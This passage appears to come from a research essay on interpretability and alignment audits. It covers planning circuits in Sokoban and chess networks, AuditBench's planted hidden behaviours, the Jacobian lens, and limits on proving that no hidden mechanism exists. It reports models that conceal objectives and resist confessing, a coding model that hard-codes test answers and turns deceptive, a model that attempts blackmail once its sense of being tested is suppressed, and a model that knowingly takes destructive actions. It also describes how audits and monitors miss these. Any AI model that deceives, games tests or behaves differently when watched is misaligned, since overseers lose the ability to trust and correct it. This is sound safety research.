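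The account also makes the odd prediction that the network should prefer whichever path connects first, even if it is longer. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly drawn paths, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. A vaguer description of the network as "looking for short paths" would have led to the wrong prediction in the first case.

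Unlike an attribution graph, which describes one prompt, these kernels are the same on every level, so the researchers could also use them to explain failures on boards larger than those in training. On zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, the plan fades before it reaches the target. If each square passed on 80% of its value to the next, about 4% (0.8¹⁵) would be left after 15 squares. With weights 1.2 times as large, each square would pass on 96%, and 54% would be left. The real network is not this simple, but multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 enabled it to solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25.

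The clear patterns described above come from averaging many kernels. Most individual kernels differ from these patterns, often by a shift or an extra square or two.

### The other 37 channels

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had stored from one move to the next. The network then recomputed those channels from the board and the remaining channels. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the path group is larger, the researchers also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. These results show that the path channels hold most of the plan that the network remembers between moves.

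The 10.5% loss is harder to interpret because it comes from erasing 21 unlabelled channels together with 16 labelled ones, and the researchers don't report a separate figure for the unlabelled group. The labelled channels could account for all of the loss, or the unlabelled ones could account for most of it. Erasing a backup planner among the 37 might also cause little or no loss while the path channels were working, for the same reason that backup heads in a language model can look useless.

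The test also covers only memory. Between moves, the network performs nine layers of computation in sequence, and erasing stored values leaves that computation in place. The erasure would hardly affect a mechanism that worked out a short plan from scratch before every move. Such replanning may explain why the network still solved some levels without its stored paths.

Some evidence suggests that the unlabelled channels carry information about future moves. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activity from the current board, and then from the board together with the moves the network went on to make. Adding the future moves raised the average correlation between predicted and actual activity from 0.16 to 0.40 for the unlabelled channels and from 0.23 to 0.48 for the combined path channels, a nearly equal gain. The researchers' notes on several unlabelled channels also include tentative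 guesses about future pushes.

This doesn't show that the 21 unlabelled channels are a second planner. The test counts the next move as a future move, and a channel could represent that move without any longer plan. The unlabelled channels might also just copy information from the path channels, with no effect on what the network does. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as not very useful. That may be right, but testing it would require erasing those channels alone, and also erasing them after disabling the path channels.

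The account fails to explain some behavior that is certainly planning. The network sometimes saves steps by pushing one box part of the way, turning to another and then returning to the first, but the researchers cannot say how it decides when to switch. Moving the player's figure by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. To keep the analysis manageable, the researchers largely set aside one of the network's two kinds of memory, although replacing that memory's contents with average values at the start of each move lowered performance by 21%.

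Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same kind of competition between directions. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the researchers found the channels in these networks by searching automatically for activity that predicts future moves in a single direction. This search would not have detected a planner that stored its plans in another form.

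### Lookahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network guides an external search, but the network can also choose moves on its own. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 100 million parameters. Each of the board's 64 squares has its own position in the network, as each token does in a language model, so researchers can look for information about a move at the squares it involves.

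In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a much weaker network does not. Each puzzle has one winning line. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the solver plays the first and third moves and the opponent plays the second.

The first experiment used activation patching, one square at a time. The replacement activity came from a board with one small change, such as a missing pawn, that spoiled the winning move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential remaining square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

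They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Deleting this one connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Deleting the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had much less effect. A probe trained on the network's activity predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network.

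The patching and the deleted connection show that the network uses information about a later move to choose an earlier one. Jenner and colleagues say that the heads they found are not a full explanation. In 83% of the puzzles they selected, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent replies by capturing the piece that the solver has just moved, usually because the solver has sacrificed it. Most effects were weaker in the rest of the selected puzzles.

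Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The layer-12 head was most important when the first two moves shared a square and the third landed elsewhere. When all three landed on the same square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more. In two other groups, including puzzles in which every move landed on a different square, no single head stood out. The computation could be spread over several heads, as in Gemma-3-27B's rhyming circuit. A description of lookahead based on the layer-12 head alone would be accurate for many sacrifices but miss much of what happens in other positions.

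Some traces of lookahead extend to the seventh move, the solver's fourth. A probe for that move had low accuracy, though better than on an untrained network. In a separate experiment, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two similarly good first moves. Disturbing the activity on the landing square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network compares alternatives instead of following a single line, but the alternatives were only three moves long, so the experiment doesn't show that the network compares lines seven moves deep.

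### Correct lookahead, wrong move

Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that Leela's network fails to solve, because they had no reason to expect the winning line inside the network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network often does contain the winning line in such puzzles. They adapted the logit lens, which turns off all the layers after a chosen one and shows which move the network would then play. In many puzzles, the winning move ranks first at some intermediate layer but drops lower in later layers.

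They call these forgotten puzzles. Filters like those of Jenner and colleagues left 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles. The network also had to give each of the solver's remaining moves more than 50% probability when shown the later positions, so it could play the rest of the winning line but did not start it.

To check whether lookahead had failed in these positions, Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three kinds of test and found the same patterns as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller causal effects. Deleting the single connection in the layer-12 head again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles.

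| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of a probe for the third move | 79% | 90% |
| Winning move ranked first without the last layer | 44% | 77% |
| Median probability of the winning move without the last layer | 26% | 47% |
| Median probability of the winning move in the full network | 16% | 80% |

These results describe forgotten puzzles as a group, and lookahead may not explain every one. The middle layers tend to favour aggressive moves, so they could sometimes pick a winning sacrifice without calculating what follows. Among puzzles where patching revealed lookahead and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer, deleting the one connection removed that move from first place in 30%. In the others, either different heads carried the same information or the move had support from elsewhere.

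In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the network still has the right answer after the last layer's attention step and loses it in the MLP step that follows. In solved puzzles, however, the last layer raises the median probability of the winning move from 47% to 80%.

The forgotten solutions have a lot in common. About 87% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they took concepts such as king safety from the handwritten scoring rules of Stockfish 8, another chess engine, and calculated how much each layer's choice of moves would change them:

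preference = Σ P(m) × (concept score after move m − concept score before it)

P(m) is the probability that the layer assigns to move m. Suppose one move improves king safety by 20 points and the only other move worsens it by 40. If the layer assigns them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, its preference is 15 − 10 = 5. If the probabilities are reversed, its preference is 5 − 30 = −25. In Leela's network, the earlier layers leaned towards attacking the opponent, and the late layers increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

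The researchers then shifted activity in the network's second-to-last layer to weaken its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. Shifting the activity in random directions helped much less. The targeted shift, with the same setting, also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose that setting.

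This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the override, but it doesn't show that the preference causes 71.7% of the cases. The same steering also solved 34% of the puzzles in which no layer had ranked the winning move first, so later layers had no solution to override. Winning moves in puzzles are mostly checks, captures and sacrifices, so almost any push towards aggression should help. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their safety concepts were only proxies for such moves, and found that this explained only part of the effect. They have not worked out how the network implements the preference.

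They also considered whether training had taught the network to play these safe moves. Leela's network is trained to imitate the moves that its external search examines most. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of it went to the winning move. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network to play the winning move. The preference probably comes from ordinary games, where avoiding sacrifices is usually sensible.

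The account of lookahead failed to predict the move because lookahead is only one influence on each move's score. Suppose that just before the last layer a sacrifice has 5 points, 3 of them from lookahead, and a quiet move has 4. The last layer subtracts 1 point from the sacrifice and adds 1 to the quiet move, which wins by 5 to 4. Removing lookahead would lower the sacrifice's final score from 4 points to 1. A researcher would correctly conclude that lookahead strongly supports the sacrifice, but the network plays the quiet move with or without it.

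Studying only solved puzzles made it easy to miss that lookahead and the rest of the network can disagree, because in those puzzles they end up agreeing. Jenner and colleagues did not claim that lookahead determines every move, and the later results do not contradict their findings. The preference for safe play may not involve any planning. If so, even a complete list of the network's planning mechanisms would not have been enough to predict its behaviour. A bad move is also poor evidence that a network has not looked ahead.

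### Tests that could expose a missing mechanism

To find a missing mechanism, researchers have to disturb everything their account treats as unimportant and see whether performance suffers. They have tested some of the three networks this way much more thoroughly than others.

| Network | Closest test of completeness | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Path-finding | Scrambling what each head should not need | A mechanism that uses the routes left intact, or that the tested paths don't require |
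| Sokoban | Erasing the memory of all 37 non-path channels | A mechanism that replans before each move, or a backup to the path channels |
| Chess | Deleting 4,095 of one head's 4,096 connections | Anything outside that head |

Causal scrubbing is the strictest of these tests because a correct account should produce almost no loss, so any substantial loss counts against it. The Sokoban test is similar but uses whole channels, and its 10.5% result shows that the path channels are not the only ones the network needs to remember. No one has tried scrambling everything in the chess network except the known lookahead mechanism. Turning off the last layer, a small step in that direction, made the network miss 23% of the puzzles it normally solves and find the winning first move in 44% of the forgotten ones.

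If Brinkmann and colleagues had stopped at paths of five edges, their account would have scored nearly perfectly even on this test but been incomplete. They could avoid this mistake because path length is an obvious thing to vary and the task allows only a limited range. However, although they trained the network on edges in random order, they analysed it only on lists that run from the leaves up to the root. Their preliminary checks on other orders suggested similar mechanisms, with some changes in which tokens serve as registers.

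## What an audit that finds nothing is worth

A search that finds no second planner is informative only if it would probably have found one had it existed. Researchers can measure how often a search succeeds by testing it on networks where they have hidden something. In the best-documented tests, they hid goals and behaviours, not planners, and the searches often failed.

### Audits of models with something to hide

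An alignment audit searches a model for unwanted goals or behaviour. The model that recommended chocolate for soup, trained by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025, exploits the known biases of reward models and conceals that it does so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams looked for this hidden objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is a poor guide to other hidden objectives.

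To get a larger sample, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treat everyone else normally. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on fictional documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, and the stronger one explicitly penalised confessions.

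The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated a model until the auditor had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if at least one prediction was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second model to write many varied text fragments, which the audited model continues outside the usual chat format. Five tools that read or alter the model's internal activity did less well. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. In the hardest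 group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. On one model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, which pointed it to features for AI governance. The researchers had also used this model while developing their tools, so this result may overstate the benefit. An audit can also fail even when its tool picks up relevant activity. On models that cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

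None of the five internal tools helped with the models that favour Anthropic researchers. Three of them read the model's activity on 50 generic prompts, on which these models presumably behaved normally. The invented path Q poses the same problem, because it was active only on legal documents.

The success rates are also generous. All 56 models have something to find and the agent always submits ten predictions, so it never has to decide whether a model is clean. Measuring false alarms would require clean models and the option of reporting nothing. With some tools, false alarms seem likely. When the agent steered models towards honesty, they often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Its success rate with this tool was only 22.3%. But Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents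 may make better use of the same tools.

### Hidden behaviours and hidden planners

An undiscovered planner would probably be harder to find than most of the behaviours planted in AuditBench. A planted behaviour eventually appears in what the model writes, which is probably why tools that never look inside the model did best. A second planner might produce the same rhymes as the first, in which case talking to the model would not reveal it. An auditor in AuditBench also only has to describe what the model does, whereas someone looking for planners has to identify a mechanism.

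Planted behaviours also come from a short period of extra training, which seems to change the model's weights in a concentrated way. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the original model's weights from the retrained model's and keeps only the dominant direction of the difference. This isolates the planted behaviour, so the change must be fairly concentrated. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make their models easier to audit than ones in which a behaviour emerged more diffusely. If a planner develops gradually during ordinary training, researchers have no otherwise identical model that lacks the planner, so they have nothing to subtract.

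The objective in Marks's model was unusually easy to spot once researchers had the right feature. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for reward-model biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 when they presented the same text without the chat format. By contrast, a planning feature such as "accountant" is an ordinary word feature, so its activity alone does not reveal a plan.

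The two problems overlap to some extent. A model with a hidden objective may well plan how to achieve it, and in both cases something the model has not written influences what it writes. But a model can also serve an objective from habit, without planning, as the chocolate example suggests, and a planner can work towards an innocent goal. A closer test would be to build a second planner into a network that already has one, tell auditors about the first, and ask whether there are others.

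### From a detection rate to a probability

Suppose that before an audit the probability of a hidden planner is p. The audit finds a planner with probability d if there is one, and raises a false alarm with probability f if there is none. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a planner after an audit that finds nothing is

P(planner | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If 20 of 100 networks contain a hidden planner, an audit that detects 25% of planners and raises no false alarms finds 5 and misses 15. Of the 95 networks that pass, 15 contain a planner, or about 16%. If the audit instead detected 90% of planners, 82 networks would pass and 2 of them, or about 2.4%, would contain one.

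| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | AuditBench, hardest models, average of all tools | 16.3% |
| 25% | Illustration | 15.8% |
| 35.5% | AuditBench, chat alone | 13.9% |
| 58.0% | AuditBench, best tool | 9.5% |
| 90% | Illustration | 2.4% |
| 99.6% | Illustration | 0.1% |

The AuditBench rows are included for scale, since their rates are for planted behaviours, not planners. Finding nothing with even the best tool would only halve the probability of a planner. To bring that probability down to one in a thousand, an audit would have to miss no more than one planner in 250.

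False alarms make a null result less reassuring, because they remove clean networks from the group that passes. If the 58% audit also flagged 30% of clean networks, the probability after a null result would be 13% instead of 9.5%. If it flagged clean networks as often as the others, the probability would stay at 20%.

For planning, 20% may also be too low a starting point, because Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets in a single model. If the starting probability is 80%, a null result from the 25% audit lowers it to 75%, and one from the 90% audit lowers it to 29%.

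Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of their prompts. That figure measures how often a graph explained something about a prompt, so it can't be used as the rate at which researchers find a hidden mechanism in a model that has one. A satisfying graph could omit a second planner, and a suspicious feature could still appear in an unsatisfying graph.

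The one-in-four figure is compatible with almost any detection rate. Suppose a planner is active on every prompt and each graph has an independent one-in-four chance of exposing it. Twenty graphs would then expose it 99.7% of the time, because 0.75²⁰ is about 0.003. They would never expose it if it were active only on prompts that nobody tries, or if it worked through attention patterns that the graphs take as given.

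### Repeating the same audit

Eight audits that each detect 25% of planners would together detect 90% if they failed independently. But a 25% detection rate might mean that the tool always finds one kind of planner, which makes up a quarter of them, and never finds the others. Repeating the audit would then add nothing, and the probability would stay at 16%. Two teams that use the same transcoder will both miss whatever features it lacks, however carefully they work.

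Real tools fall between these extremes. In AuditBench, the agent with chat alone identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. If the two behaviours were equally common, one run would succeed 60% of the time. If that rate applied to both behaviours, at least one of two runs would succeed 84% of the time. The correct figure is 73%, because the second run succeeds mostly on the behaviour that the first run usually finds.

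A different tool can help more than a second run, even if the tool is worse overall. The researchers also gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program that tests models in long conversations. The agent's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, but the agent identified deference in 41 of 64 runs and concern for animals in 37. One run with chat alone and one with Petri would together find these two behaviours 85% of the time, assuming the runs fail independently for a given behaviour. The benefit would usually be smaller, because these two behaviours show the contrast especially well.

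### Null results from production models

Lindsey and colleagues discuss using attribution graphs in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. They write that if the graphs revealed no problem, this would provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because there is a significant chance that the method missed the problem. For example, the estimated probability that the model is dangerous might fall from 20% to 16%.

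Lindsey and colleagues apply the same caution to one of their own graphs. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. Haiku described using a calculator, although it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. Haiku appeared to have guessed, but they say they cannot rule out a computation that the graph missed. For example, Haiku might have favoured certain digits because cosines are most often close to 1 or −1.

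Newer tools detect some things that earlier ones did not. One is the Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's July 2026 study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. To build it, researchers calculate how a small change to the activity h at layer ℓ and position t would change the activity in the final layer, at that position and at later ones. They average these effects over many positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer:

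J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens then scores every token in the vocabulary as

scores = W J(ℓ) h(ℓ, t)

where W is the fixed matrix that the model uses to turn its final activity into token scores. The top tokens are words that the activity tends to make the model produce, now or later. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens listed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". The older logit lens leaves out J(ℓ), and so assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the last.

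The researchers applied the Jacobian lens and the logit lens to Marks's model at the start of its answers. With the Jacobian lens, they consistently found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens, even for questions such as 17 times 23. With the logit lens, they found neither word. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. An auditor who had only the logit lens could therefore have passed a model that carried a constant sign of its objective. However, the researchers knew which two words to look for, so the test doesn't measure how often an uninformed auditor would notice them.

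One model had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly deceptive. On ordinary coding requests, the Jacobian lens listed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which were essentially absent in a clean baseline. On prompts unrelated to coding, it showed no such signal. This fits the model's behaviour, which is misaligned only when coding. An auditor who tried only everyday conversation would therefore have found nothing.

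The lens can also help explain why a test of behaviour found nothing. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and discovers that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials, but in 71% of them it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. After the researchers removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in 3% of trials and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused on ethical grounds in most trials, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. But the original result alone would have made the model look safer than it was.

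### What the Jacobian lens misses

The workspace study does not claim that any sophisticated plan must be visible through the lens. The lens reads a component that never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in a model's activity, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It misses ideas that have no one-token name, and it lists concepts without showing how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together, but a reader would have to guess what the model was doing with them.

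For planning, the most serious gap is that well-practised computation can bypass the part of the activity that the lens reads. For example, a model can use the length of a line to decide when to start a new one without the length appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked the model for the length directly, the number did appear. They suggest that a misaligned behaviour could also become automatic if training reinforced it enough. The same might happen to planning that occurs on every couplet, although the lens does detect at least one rhyming plan.

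That plan was part of a test in which an automated investigator judged 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 had represented internally in six transcripts, one of which was the carrot-and-rabbit couplet. On that transcript and three others, the investigator did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with a more resource-intensive method that translates the model's internal activity into sentences.

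In another transcript, the model answered an English message in Russian. The lens listed no Russian-related tokens before the first cue, the word "vodka", so the investigator concluded that the model had no Russian-specific representations at that point. According to the more resource-intensive method, the model had already represented the user as Russian. If that method was right, the lens missed the representation and the investigator was wrong to conclude that it was absent. But that method can also produce descriptions with no basis in the model's activity, and the researchers used its findings as the correct answers, so they can't be sure which tool was wrong.

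### What Anthropic claims about its deployed models

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and the results of its safety tests, reports a positive finding from interpretability. The model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and the analyses indicate that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

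The company also makes a claim about what is absent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, which roughly means a serious problem that affects the model across many situations and that the company has not noticed. It gives four supporting arguments:

| Basis of the argument | Verdict on unknown severe or pervasive misalignment |
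|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training processes | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training of the models in question | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

An audit that finds nothing would belong mainly in the last row. None of the four arguments reaches "very unlikely" alone, so the conclusion depends on how independent they are. Suppose the probability of misalignment is 20% before considering the arguments, and each one halves the odds. If they are independent, the probability falls to about 1.5%. If all four rest on the same evidence, it falls only to 11%. The true figure is probably in between, because the good record of earlier models partly depends on assessments that could have missed the same problems.

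The report lists several limitations that could make a null result wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise evaluations more often, than Anthropic believes. Some misalignment might appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected. Relevant capabilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as models grow. The overall argument therefore does not depend entirely on finding nothing. The report also claims that if pervasive misalignment did exist unnoticed, Anthropic would still be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

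In September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The November card for Fable and Mythos 5.2, which also has a section on examining the model from the inside, kept the rating at "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but describes such assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes". To check such a rating, an outsider would need to know how often the same assessment catches deliberately planted problems.

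### One layer of evidence or a way to rule problems out

People who work on interpretability disagree about how much this matters. Some accept interpretability as one source of evidence among several. The workspace study recommends the lens as a useful but incomplete addition to other auditing methods, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims for complete reverse-engineering.

A tool can be worth using even if its null results are nearly worthless. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden problem, and an audit detects 25% of such problems and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean models. A null result lowers the probability of a problem to 16%, but a positive result raises it to 86%. Developers can act on the positive results and rely on monitoring and restricted access for what the audit misses.

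Others want interpretability to become reliable enough to rule out problems. Lindsey and colleagues call the gaps in current understanding "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that powerful models are aligned and controllable, though they think work on the known limitations can close them. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by an OpenAI researcher, also defends full understanding as the goal. The strongest reason to want this reliability is that most other evidence depends on the model's behaviour, so a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could make several sources misleading at once. Interpretability would then have to provide most of the evidence, and a detection rate of 25% or even 58% would be too low.

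The first position seems more reasonable for deciding whether to release a model, since developers aren't certain about anything else either, and monitoring can limit the damage from a mistake. That position is much less helpful for showing that a network contains only one planner. A second planner need not change anything the model does, so behavioural tests and monitoring contribute little, and nearly all the evidence would have to come from looking inside the network.

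## Theoretical limits on proving that no other mechanism exists

Even if researchers could record everything inside a network without error, they might still be unable to say which mechanism produces a given output, because several explanations can fit the network equally well.

### Several circuits in one network

A circuit is the set of parts that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they fix the rest of the network at constant values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts. The network outputs the exclusive or (⊕) of its parts, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise.

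| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ |
| v₆ | 0 |

Identical parts cancel, so the output is always x₂. Part v₁ alone gives the same output. So does any pairing of v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅, because x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂. The network therefore has five circuits that are correct on every input and contain nothing unnecessary, and no part belongs to all five.

Removing any one of v₁ to v₅ from the intact network spoils the output, because the others no longer combine to x₂. Someone who tested necessity would therefore report five parts, while someone who tested sufficiency might report only v₁, and each would be right about the property they tested.

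Trained networks can be ambiguous in the same way. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one fits the evidence. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises the results: several circuits with no errors, several interpretations of one circuit, and several algorithms that matched one network under causal tests. The competing algorithms are the biggest problem for claims about planning, because if two algorithms pass the same tests and only one has a variable for the future word, those tests can't settle whether the network plans.

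Larger networks probably have more alternative mechanisms. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with few parts in common can all be faithful to one behaviour. The proof relies on there being so many possible circuits that some must add up to nearly the same result, as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both make 5. If the network's top answer leads by a clear margin, these near-matches produce the same prediction.

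*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular neuron groups in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This doesn't contradict the theorem, even though a confident model's larger margin might suggest the opposite pattern, because the theorem concerns whole networks and the experiment tested small groups of neurons.

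The circuit researchers find also depends on how they search for it. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), swapping in equivalent examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. It also cites an experiment in which varying the inputs produced circuits with different structures that did the same computation. So two different circuits may or may not be two different mechanisms.

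Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics detected responses to human emotions in a dead fish. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

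A circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly may be one of several that could, so perfect reproduction does not prove that it is the only mechanism. Nor does this non-uniqueness show that a particular network has a second planner. Each circuit in the toy example works when the other parts are off, but that is little evidence of what it contributes when they are on. An exclusivity claim also needs a rule for counting mechanisms, so that two descriptions of the same activity count as one and two separate pathways count as two. Separate pathways do occur. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a study of Llama-2 7B in which several circuits write the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning.

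Whether researchers notice parallel planning pathways depends on the intervention. If either of two planners is enough to make the model write "an", corrupting only one changes nothing, but restoring one when both are corrupted brings "an" back and so reveals that planner. If the model needs both, corrupting either one reveals it, but restoring only one doesn't help. An experimenter who suspects parallel planners should therefore restore activity as well as corrupt it, although this still requires some idea of where to look.

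### What a finite number of experiments can certify

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask which claims about a mechanism any finite series of interventions could settle. They consider all the mechanisms that would make a claim false, and find the one that is hardest to tell apart from the real network. D* is the average evidence that each intervention provides against that mechanism, when the experimenter chooses interventions as well as possible. If α is the acceptable risk of certifying a false claim, then certifying a true one takes, on average, at least

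log(1/α) / D*

interventions. At a risk of 5%, log(1/α) is about 3, so a D* of 0.01 means at least 300 interventions. If D* is zero, no number is enough.

Measuring the wrong thing can give a D* of zero. He and colleagues built two four-unit networks that respond identically to every input at a particular delay. In one, the units feed back into each other, and in the other, the signal passes straight along a chain. Inputs and outputs at that delay can never distinguish the two networks, but recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

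An exclusivity claim has a D* of zero even with full access. Suppose an otherwise identical network has a second planner that is active on one prompt in a million. If prompts are drawn at random, each one provides about 0.000001 units of evidence against this alternative, so ruling it out takes at least 3 million prompts. Ruling out a planner active on one prompt in a billion takes at least 3 billion. Exclusivity requires that there be no such planner, however rare, so the hardest alternative is indistinguishable from the real network. This follows from He and colleagues' theorem, although they don't discuss planning. Showing only that no second planner is active on more than 1% of prompts takes about 300 prompts, provided that the test always detects an active planner, which is hard to ensure.

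He and colleagues certified some universal claims with a threshold of this kind. They studied attention heads in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, on tasks such as recalling a country's capital. In each trial, they patched the outputs of some heads between two prompts with different answers and checked whether the model's answer switched. To certify that at most k heads suffice, they needed just one set that worked often enough. They certified 220 of 223 such claims, using 32 to about 45,000 interventions for each.

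Showing that no smaller set works requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all 56,280 to 165,600 pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. Each pair needed only about two interventions, probably because a failure is strong evidence against a pair. A pair that worked at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time. Testing many pairs doesn't raise the risk of falsely concluding that none works, because the audit would still have to mistakenly reject the particular pair that does.

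All 118 of these negative claims passed, which shows that it is possible to certify an absence in a real language model. But the number of interventions required grows quickly with the size of the groups tested. The rhyming circuit in Gemma-3-27B needed five heads. A model with 600 heads has more than 600 billion groups of five, so testing them all at two interventions per group would take over a trillion interventions. The certificates also don't rule out a pair of heads that changes the answer 80% of the time, or any mechanism outside the attention heads.

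### The cost of finding every circuit

A more efficient search might avoid testing each set separately, but in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove limits on how much this can help. They study multi-layer perceptrons, the same kind of network as the MLP layers in a transformer. They treat each neuron as a separate part, so a network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible circuits, or about 10³⁰.

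| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the right output on one input? | NP-complete |
| Is there one that gives the right output on all inputs? | Complete for a class above NP |
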